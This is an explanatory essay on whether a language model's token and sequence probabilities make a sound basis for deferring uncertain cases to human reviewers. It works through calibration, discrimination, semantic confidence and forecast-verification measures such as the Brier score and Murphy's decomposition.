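# Is a language model's sequence-level confidence a sound basis for deferring to humans?

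## How token probabilities become a rule for deferring to a person

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Organisations use these models to screen social media posts, support clinicians and repair software, and the models make mistakes in all of these jobs. A common safeguard is deferral, or escalation, in which the system acts on the model's answer when a confidence score is high and passes the case to a person when the score is low. Computing the score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already assigns a probability to every piece of text it writes. The system doesn't need a second model or an extra query.

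Using a model's probabilities to decide when to defer to a person is an older idea than language models. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, trace it to Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers on optical character recognition, the automatic reading of printed text. A character reader picks one label from a short list, and that label has one probability. A language model's answer can be any length and has a probability for each token, so someone has to choose how to combine them into one number.

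### From token probabilities to the probability of an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. The software then selects either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and adds it to the text. This process repeats with the longer text until the software selects a token that marks the end of the answer. A token probability is the probability the model assigned to a selected token, given the prompt and everything written before it.

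The chain rule of probability turns these numbers into a probability for the whole answer. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

with one factor per token. The product is the sequence probability. The rule does not assume that tokens are independent, since each factor already takes account of all the earlier ones. The result is the chance that the model would write exactly this string if the software drew every token at random from the model's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that this is the only confidence signal a model has by construction. Developers have to elicit or interpret all the others.

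Programmers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves, because the product of hundreds of numbers below 1 can be too small for a computer to store accurately. The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of any smaller probability is negative, so a log probability ("logprob") close to 0 means high confidence. In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifies a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. It chooses "Art", with a log probability of −0.028 (a probability of 97.2%), over "Sports", with −4.278 (1.4%).

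### Reducing an answer to one number

Suppose a moderation model reads a post and answers "This post is unsafe", in four tokens with the invented probabilities 0.90, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.88. Five common formulas give five different sequence-level scores:

| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Length-normalised likelihood (geometric mean) | fourth root of the product | 0.82 |
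| Arithmetic mean | sum of the four, divided by 4 | 0.83 |
| Lowest token | "post" | 0.60 |
| Decision token | "unsafe" | 0.88 |

In logarithms, the first row is −0.105 − 0.511 − 0.051 − 0.128 = −0.795, and exponentiating that sum gives 0.45 again. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, because nearly every new token multiplies it by a probability below 1. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) uses the reciprocal of that mean, called perplexity. Here it is 1.22, and higher values mean less confidence.

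Both kinds of mean can hide a single doubtful token among many easy ones. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, argue that this matters in software repair, where most tokens copy existing code and one wrong token can break the program. They compared five scores on three code-revision tasks with 14 models, and the lowest token probability was the best calibrated. But they note that a token may have a low probability only because several others would have worked equally well. In the example, the token with the lowest probability is "post", which might have been "message" or "comment", and the choice doesn't affect whether the content is unsafe.

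The decision-token probability avoids that problem by using only the token that carries the verdict. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, define it as the probability of the final decision token given all the text before it, including any reasoning the model wrote first. They relabel options longer than one token as A, B, C and so on. A free-form answer, such as a summary or a paragraph of medical advice, has no such token, so the developer has to use one of the other formulas. *TRACE* (2026) also lists the probability of the first token and the share of tokens above a fixed cut-off, and *Functional Entropy* (2026) includes the average gap between the most likely token and the runner-up.

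### The deferral rule

The operator chooses a threshold. If the score reaches it, the system acts on the answer; otherwise, it sends the case to a person. With a threshold of 0.80, a system that uses the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean or the decision token's probability removes the post above on its own, while one that uses the product or the lowest token probability sends it to a moderator. Only the formula differs between the two cases, so a threshold has no definite meaning until the operator has fixed the formula.

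*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested a more realistic moderation case, giving six general-purpose models about 1,400 items from seven safety test sets. Each item was a two-option question in which (A) flags the content as unsafe and (B) does not. In one item, a person writes that coming out to their parents was very hard and also freeing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged it, although nothing in it is harmful.

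Suppose a model gives such a post a probability of 0.62 for (A), 0.31 for (B) and 0.07 for all other tokens (the numbers are again invented). Hu's procedure drops the other tokens and rescales the two remaining probabilities to add up to 1, so (A) gets 0.62 / 0.93 = 0.67. The model's answer is "flag" and its score is 0.67. If the threshold is 0.80, the score is too low for the system to act on, so it leaves the post up and sends it to a moderator, who can see that it is harmless. If the model had given 0.90 to (A) and 0.05 to (B), the score would have been 0.95, and the system would have taken the post down without anyone looking at it.

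*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a Google developer tutorial, suggests accepting a classification only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold such as 90%. It also suggests flagging a case for human review when the log probabilities of the top two labels are too close. Fanconi and van der Schaar place a larger model between a small model and the human expert, so the expert sees only the cases that remain uncertain.

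Two numbers describe a threshold's effect. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone, and the accepted-error rate is the share of those cases it gets wrong (Hu's term is selective risk). If 700 of 1,000 posts reach the threshold and the model is wrong on 35 of those, coverage is 70% and the accepted-error rate is 5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It lowers the accepted-error rate only if wrong answers are more common among the low scores. Deferring cases at random would, on average, leave the accepted-error rate unchanged, so random deferral is the natural baseline.

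### Calibration and discrimination

Operators may read the score as the probability that an answer is right, which requires that nine in ten answers scored 0.9 be correct. They may also use it to rank answers, which requires that wrong answers score lower than right ones. Forecasters call the first property calibration and the second discrimination.

High confidence does not guarantee a correct answer. In one test in the OpenAI guide, a model had to judge whether an article about Ada Lovelace contained enough information to answer a question that the article only partly covered. The model answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%. The guide warns that this probability measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct.

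To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a score and a right-or-wrong label for each answer. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of right answers there. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against score; a calibrated model follows the diagonal, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

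ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

In an example with 100 answers, 60 have scores averaging 0.90, and 48 of those (80%) are right. The other 40 have scores averaging 0.60, and 22 of those (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push the ECE towards zero by giving its overall accuracy as the score for every answer. Doing so does not improve the Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, in the same way.

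The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

A score can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Consider two models that each answer ten questions and get seven right:

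| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each right answer | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Score of each wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| ECE (ten equal-width bins) | 0 | 0.28 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model X is useless for deferral despite being perfectly calibrated, because any threshold either accepts or defers all ten answers. Model Y is badly overconfident, but a threshold of 0.97 defers exactly its three errors to a person. An operator who treats Y's scores as accurate probabilities of being correct might set the threshold at 0.90 and accept all ten answers, with a 30% error rate.

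A team with time to review 200 posts a day can take the 200 with the lowest scores, which requires only the ranking that AUROC measures. Calibration becomes important when someone wants to choose a threshold by reading the score as a probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't measure whether the scores are accurate as probabilities. That judgement is too harsh for deferral, where the ranking can be enough.

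Among the five models in Hu's main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error (0.127, against 0.168 for Gemma-2-9B), but deferral reduced its error rate less than Gemma's. When Hu deferred the least confident half of the items, Gemma's error rate on the rest fell by about half, from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's fell by roughly a quarter, from about 32% to 24.7%.

Calibration is also much easier to fix than ranking. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds between the two options by a constant, which the developer fits on cases with known answers. A constant of 3 turns Model Y's 0.99 into 0.82 and its 0.95 into 0.73. In Hu's tests, this step cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Rescaling of this kind leaves the order of the items unchanged, as it did in those tests, so it can't fix a score that ranks errors poorly.

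### Other signals, and access to the probabilities

Token probabilities have three main rivals:

- Verbalised confidence is a probability or confidence phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "I am 80% sure".
- P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" (or "yes") when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.
- Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that express the most common meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer.

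For all six of Hu's general-purpose models, verbalised confidence was better calibrated than the decision-token probability but ranked errors less well, which again shows why calibration and ranking need separate treatment. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a shift towards verbalised confidence in newer OpenAI models that grade summaries. With GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, agreement with human ratings depended less on how subjective the grading task was when the score came from verbalised confidence than when it was built from token probabilities.

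A deferral rule based on token probabilities needs access to them, and some commercial models don't provide it. According to Hsiao, Google's Gemini returned log probabilities at version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether Gemini's omission was a bug, and was told it was intended for all 3.x models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Claude has never returned log probabilities, and Anthropic's documentation page *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the field as always empty. Such a rule is therefore mostly an option for organisations that run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, or that use a commercial service that still returns the probabilities.

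Further training also changes a model's token probabilities, so a threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit the next. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then train it to follow instructions or do a particular job. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example inputs paired with the desired outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own outputs, and training reinforces those whose final answer passes a check.

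### The question in testable form

"Cases that need a person" could mean cases the model gets wrong or cases on which people themselves disagree. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can be higher where people disagree more, so that deferring by raw confidence keeps satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language from the reviewers best placed to judge them. Errors are easier to count than disagreement, provided the cases have agreed answers. On such cases, we can test whether deferring the low-scoring answers leaves a much lower error rate among the accepted ones than deferring the same number at random, and whether a threshold that achieves this still does so when the prompt wording, answer length, model training or mix of cases changes.

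## Theory: what the probability of a string says about the truth of an answer

A sequence probability is the chance that the model would write one exact string of tokens. An operator who uses it to decide when to defer to a human wants the chance that the answer is true. A developer can add up the probabilities of all the strings that share a meaning to get the chance that the model would express that meaning in any wording. Treating that total as the chance that the answer is true requires an argument about what training does to a model.

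A base model is trained to predict text, with no direct check on whether the text is true. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, called cross-entropy, over a very large body of text. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) points out that such a model captures what people are likely to write, which is not the same as what is plausible or possible.

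A true continuation can therefore have a tiny probability. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of the word "airplane" after two openings, using a small model, SmolLM2-135M. The probability was 0.0055 after "A computer is not an", where the word makes a true sentence, and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an", where it makes a false one. They estimated that roughly 53 continuations were plausible after the negative opening, so each got only a small share of the probability. The word was still about 170 times as probable in the true sentence as in the false one, which is informative, but no sensible threshold would accept a score of 0.0055.

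### Adding up the phrasings

The probability of a meaning m is the sum of the probabilities of all the strings that express it:

P(m | x) = Σ p(y | x), over every string y that expresses m

Suppose a model answers two questions, with these invented probabilities:

| Question | Strings | Best string | Its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" 0.45; "It's Paris" 0.25; "The capital of France is Paris" 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
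| What is the capital of Australia? | "Sydney" 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The capital of Australia is Canberra. If the system defers whenever the probability of its best string is below 0.50, it sends the correct answer to a person and acts on the wrong one. If it instead defers whenever the probability of the answer's meaning is below 0.80, it acts on the correct answer and sends the wrong one to a person.

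Ranking answers by the probability of their most likely string goes wrong because some answers can be phrased in more ways than others. If every answer's probability were split among its phrasings in the same proportions, each top string would hold the same fraction of its meaning's probability, and ranking by string would match ranking by meaning. But a yes-or-no verdict has few natural wordings and an explanation has many, so a system that handles both will defer some answers merely because they are easy to rephrase.

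Nobody can list every string that expresses a meaning. The usual substitute is semantic confidence, which requires many sampled answers to each question.

### Where an answer ends

The sum makes sense only if the strings exclude one another, and this depends on whether the software counts the end-of-sequence token, the one that marks the end of an answer. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025), in *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, illustrate this with the question of where to find St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel. In their example the model starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8. It then either stops (0.6) or adds "city" (0.4), after which it always stops:

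- "vatican", then the end token: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- "vatican city", then the end token: 0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.32
- all other answers: 0.20

A program that leaves out the end token gives "vatican" a score of 0.8, which is the probability that the answer begins with "vatican". This already includes "vatican city", so adding 0.32 for "vatican city" brings the total to 1.12, which is impossible for a probability. Length normalisation causes a similar problem. Without the end token, the geometric mean for "vatican city" is the square root of 0.32, or 0.57, and the two scores add up to 1.37.

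In this example the mistake is nearly harmless, because both strings name the same place and 0.8 happens to be the correct total for that meaning. It would matter more for a moderation model whose possible answers include "safe" and "safe for adults only", which begin alike but call for different actions. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues note that it is not always clear whether a calculation includes the end token, so an operator who borrows a threshold from another system needs to check this.

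They also ran a test on 500 trivia questions with one model, Falcon-40B-Instruct. Their measure of uncertainty was 1 minus the total probability of the distinct answers they had sampled, so with a single sample it was 1 minus the sequence probability. When they counted the end token, the measure identified wrong answers about as well as predictive entropy, an established measure that averages log probabilities over samples. When they left out the end token and normalised for length, the measure did worst of all and deteriorated as they drew more samples. One model and 500 questions are too few to establish which formula is best, but the arithmetic above doesn't depend on this test.

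### Surface form competition

Holtzman and colleagues described how a model's probability splits between phrasings of an answer in multiple-choice tests, and named this surface form competition. Evaluators at the time often computed the probability a model gave to each option's text after the question, and took the most probable option as the model's answer. One question asked what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so a wrong option can come out as more probable. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada", but it ranked "Canada" higher when the correct option was written as "U.S. of A."

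Holtzman and colleagues proposed dividing each option's probability by the probability it has without the question:

score(y) = p(y | question) / p(y | short neutral prompt)

For the bath question, the neutral prompt was "? the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is rare after either prompt, so dividing its probability after the question by its probability after the neutral prompt largely cancels that rarity. The resulting ratio is the factor by which the question made the phrase more likely, and its logarithm is called domain conditional pointwise mutual information.

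The correction often helped. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question, and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. It was the best method or tied for best on 10 of the 16 test sets for that model. But accuracy fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another science set, where the right options were often stock phrases that were likely whatever the question.

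To check whether competition was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in a test of cause and effect. In the original form, the evaluator gives the model "The bar closed because" and compares the probabilities of "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed form, the evaluator gives the model each reason in turn and measures the probability of "the bar closed". That string is always the same, so it has no rival phrasings among the options. In the original form, "it was 3 AM" had a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, so the second was over fifty times less probable. In the reversed form, "the bar closed" had a log probability of about −12 after either reason.

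The evidence is weaker over the whole test. Reversal improved the accuracy of plain probability scoring for four of the eight models, reduced it for three and left one unchanged. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. These results give only limited support to Holtzman and colleagues' conclusion that competition is the main reason plain scoring does worse than their correction. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the gain.

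Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show that competition among synonyms cannot change the chosen option when the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

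Showing the options in the prompt usually meets this condition. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed them as A, B, C and D and gave one worked example, all six models put nearly all their probability on the letters. For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of answers. Accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the options. Two models trained only to predict text, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, which was also when they put the least probability on them. Holtzman's correction generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models tested, both instruction-tuned.

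For deferral, the size of the score matters as well as which option wins. In the bath example, the same answer wins throughout, but the probability of its meaning could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, so a threshold of 0.60 doesn't settle whether to defer. Lettered options shrink that range almost to nothing, which is a good reason to use a decision-token probability wherever the task allows one. Holtzman's ratio can't replace that probability because it can exceed 1. Wiegreffe and colleagues also observe that it penalises an option that is the answer to many different questions. The ratio was designed for choosing among the options for one question, whereas a deferral rule has to compare answers to different questions.

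### The subject matter in the score

Even with only one phrasing per meaning, some things are rarer to say than others. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, work this out for grammar. They treat a string s as the product of a message m and a variable g, which is 1 if the writer expressed the message grammatically and 0 if the writer made an error:

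P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), over all messages m and both values of g

A good model of English could assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence "He went to the store herself" than to the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia".

If errors are rare, the formula simplifies. Let ε be the small probability of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make at that point. Then, approximately:

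- log P(grammatical string) = log P(its message)
- log P(ungrammatical string) = log P(its most likely message) + log(ε / K)

A grammatical error lowers a sentence's log probability by a roughly fixed amount, but the log probabilities of different messages can differ by much more. Comparing two sentences with the same message isolates the effect of the error. When sentences have different messages, the differences between messages can hide that effect. Hu and colleagues therefore predicted that probability might separate unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly.

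They tested this with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B on five English datasets. Within matched pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence the higher score about 80% of the time. When they pooled all the sentences, none of the five scoring formulas had an AUROC above 0.75. Averaging the log probability over tokens was one of the two best formulas, so adjusting for length helped somewhat.

Deferral also involves comparing unpaired strings, such as diagnoses for two different patients. We might expect the same difficulty there, with a true answer about a rare disease scoring below a false one about a common cold. Hu and colleagues did not test this inference from grammaticality to truth, and the analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, the question in the prompt largely determines what the answer is about, so answers should vary less than free-standing sentences do. Second, a false answer makes a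 different claim rather than expressing the true one badly, so there is no reason to expect falsehood to lower the probability by a fixed amount. A model may have learned a misconception so well that it gives the false answer the higher probability.

### Arguments for trusting the probabilities

Despite these problems, the probability of a single string has a respectable derivation as a measure of uncertainty. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, start from proper scoring rules, which grade probability forecasts so that reporting the true probabilities gives the best average grade. A logarithmic rule leads to the entropy of all possible answers, which a developer has to estimate by sampling. A zero-one rule checks only whether the outcome was the most likely string, and it leads to a much simpler measure:

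uncertainty = 1 − p(most likely string | x)

They approximate the most likely string by greedy decoding, which can miss it. For example, if the most likely first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, greedy decoding finds a string with a probability of 0.30. It misses a string with a probability of 0.40 if the other first token, at 0.4, has a certain continuation. In their experiments, the score from this single output still matched or beat measures that need many samples.

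The derivation concerns the uncertainty of the model's output. Its zero-one rule counts a different wording as a miss. The full formula also has a term for the possibility that another model would fit the world better. Estimating that term requires averaging over every model the training data could support, so Aichberger and colleagues leave it out, as earlier work usually does. They acknowledge that a model trained on consistent but inaccurate data can have low uncertainty and still be wrong.

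*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) connects string probability to truth more directly. It divides all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and turns a base model into a classifier that accepts a string if the model assigns it a probability above 1 divided by the number of errors. A model that rarely generated errors would make a good classifier, so where no classifier can do well, the model must generate errors. For example, no classifier can do well on birthdays that never appear in the training data, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, with no pattern to learn.

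Deferral can still catch such errors. A model that spread its probability evenly over 365 dates would give each about 0.003, so its answer would fall below any ordinary threshold and go to a person. This method depends on whether a model's probability spreads out when its answers are unreliable.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect this of base models. They use a function B that assigns each answer string to a group, given the question. To study meaning, they choose a B that groups strings with the same meaning. The probability of a group is the sum given earlier, and the model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most probable group. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where the confidence is 0.7, the most probable meaning should be right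 70% of the time.

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Training could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every string in the largest group, in proportion, until the group's total was 0.6. The choice of wording within the group would stay the same, so only the loss on the group itself would change:

- at 0.7: −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696
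- at 0.6: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

This assumes that the wrong answers also keep their relative proportions. A miscalibrated model can therefore still be improved, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a well-trained base model should already have this improvement.

The difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the very first token, before it has written anything. It can do so only if it can already predict, from the question alone, how its possible answers divide among meanings. The full argument has three steps, with different degrees of support:

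| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss | Proved, for any grouping function |
| Training a base model leaves no easily learned adjustment unused | Assumed; earlier work proves a weaker result |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict how its own answers divide among meanings | Conjectured; they prove that a small addition to the model can represent it, given the model's confidence at each point in the answer |

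In this theory, an answer counts as right if it agrees with reference answers that resemble the training text. The theory therefore does not rule out high confidence in a common misconception that the training text repeats. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around such misconceptions.

### Tests of semantic calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two datasets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The prompts asked for a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets only, step-by-step reasoning before the answer. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model's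 unaltered probabilities and grouped them by meaning, using another language model to group the factual answers. They compared the largest group's share of the 50 answers with how often that group's answer was right.

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments, whether they replied in a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and calibration was no better in the more accurate direct-answering base models. That fits the theory, which requires a model to predict its own answers but not to get them right.

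Calibration often failed in two conditions, one of which was further training that optimises something other than cross-entropy. Three versions of Mistral-7B show this well because they share a lineage. The first was the base model, and the second had been through supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as the original training. Both were better calibrated than the third, which had also undergone direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Later experiments on further training, including reinforcement learning, show how much the effect on calibration varies with the method.

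The other condition was step-by-step reasoning, which made both base and instruction-tuned models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems. A model that works out its answer as it writes can't predict that answer from the question alone, so the theory no longer applies. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the 50 samples than its accuracy warranted. An operator who treated that share as the probability that the answer was right would send people many answers that needed no review. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 problems, so no single correction would work for both problem sets.

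The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models and each response style, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted poorly, the model tended to be badly calibrated. The poor predictions came from the reasoning prompts and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences. These results support the mechanism but don't establish it, because they cover only 15 combinations of model and response style, all on GSM8K.

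These conditions exclude many working systems, since developers commonly deploy instruction-tuned models and often have them reason before they answer. The proof also covers only calibration, and a calibrated score can still be useless for ranking. The deferral trials address whether semantic confidence works in practice for deciding when to defer.

Above all, the result applies to semantic confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues estimated from 50 samples per question, and not to the probability of one string. In the example above, a calibrated base model could have a semantic confidence of 0.90 in "Paris" and be right on 90% of such questions, while its best string had a probability of 0.45. If B put every string in a group of its own, calibration would mean that the best string's probability matched how often the reference answer used exactly those words. That frequency equals the chance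 of being right only when each meaning has a single string, as when the model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter.

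## What forecast verification asks of a score that triggers deferral

The probability of a string is not guaranteed to equal the chance that the answer is right, but it can still be a useful forecast of whether the answer is correct. An operator can collect answers that people have already checked, pair each score with its outcome, and measure how good the forecasts were. Meteorologists call this verification, and they developed most of its methods for forecasts of rain. The methods require only these pairs, so they apply to any sequence-level score and to alternatives such as verbalised confidence.

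Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, base verification on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which records how often each forecast occurs with each outcome. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers and, to keep the arithmetic short, only three different scores:

| Score | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 630 | 70 | 700 | 90% |
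| 0.80 | 140 | 60 | 200 | 70% |
| 0.60 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

The model is overconfident at every score, with an ECE of 0.085. Wrong answers do tend to score lower, and the AUROC is 0.74.

### The Brier score and honest forecasts

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a grade that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), he complained that existing grades encouraged "playing the system". His solution was to average the squared differences between forecast and outcome. For n answers with scores s and outcomes y (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the usual modern form is:

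Brier score = (1/n) Σ (s − y)²

Brier's original formula sums the squared errors for every possible outcome, so with two outcomes it gives twice this value. A right answer scored 0.95 adds a penalty of 0.0025, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The penalties average 0.13875 over the 1,000 answers, which is a little better than the 0.16 that would result from giving every answer a score of 0.80, the overall accuracy.

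A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. The expected Brier penalty for a score of s is:

0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s² = 0.21 + (s − 0.7)²

If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected squared difference between the confidence score s and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) is lowest at s = 0.7. The expected absolute difference is 0.7 − 0.4s, which keeps falling until s reaches 1. A developer who tuned scores to reduce the absolute difference would therefore be training the model to claim certainty.

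The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it is the loss used to train base models. But training applies it to forecasts of the next token rather than forecasts of whether the answer is correct.

### Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.13875 could come from poor calibration, poor discrimination or hard questions. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated these. Group the answers by score, and let nₖ be the number of answers in group k, sₖ their score, aₖ their accuracy and ā the accuracy of all n answers. Then:

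Brier score = Σ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − sₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

The first sum, reliability, measures the distance between scores and accuracies. Lower values are better, despite the name, and 0 is perfect. The second sum, resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies depart from the overall accuracy. It lowers the Brier score, so higher values are better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall accuracy.

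| Score | Reliability term | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.7 × (0.90 − 0.95)² = 0.00175 | 0.7 × (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.007 |
| 0.80 | 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.002 | 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.80)² = 0.002 |
| 0.60 | 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.60)² = 0.009 | 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.80)² = 0.025 |
| Sum | 0.01275 | 0.034 |

Uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and 0.01275 − 0.034 + 0.16 = 0.13875, as before. Almost three quarters of the resolution comes from the 100 answers with the lowest score. Most of a score's resolution can therefore come from identifying a small batch of bad answers, even if the score is little help in finding errors among the answers an operator most wants to accept.

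The Brier score's uncertainty term depends on accuracy, so Brier scores from different models or test sets are hard to compare. For a model that is right 95% of the time, this term is only 0.0475. Giving every answer a score of 0.95 would produce a Brier score equal to that term, far lower than 0.13875, even though a constant score is useless for choosing which answers to defer.

In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets the terms more practically, as differences between Brier scores. In the example, the Brier score is 0.13875 for the raw scores, 0.126 for recalibrated scores (each replaced by the accuracy of its group) and 0.16 for a constant score equal to the overall accuracy. The reliability term is the improvement from recalibration, 0.13875 − 0.126 = 0.01275. Resolution is the improvement of the recalibrated scores over the constant score,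 0.16 − 0.126 = 0.034.

Siegert adds that the constant forecast is often too easy to beat. In his study of European summer temperature forecasts, which used a related score, replacing the long-run average with a simple forecast from the previous year's temperature cut the resolution term from 0.079 to 0.043. A deferral system also has simple alternatives, such as question type or answer length. If deferring by answer length alone catches almost as many errors as deferring by token probabilities, the probabilities add little.

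Choosing a system for deferral by Brier score alone can lead to the wrong choice. In the earlier ten-question example, Model X gave every answer the same score, while Model Y ranked every right answer above every wrong one. X still has the better Brier score, 0.21 against 0.27. But X's resolution is 0, and Y's is 0.21, the highest possible with 70% accuracy. Recalibration would reduce Y's Brier score to 0 and leave X's at 0.21.

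Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, criticises several standard forecast checks for testing some form of calibration while ignoring how much information the forecasts contain.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

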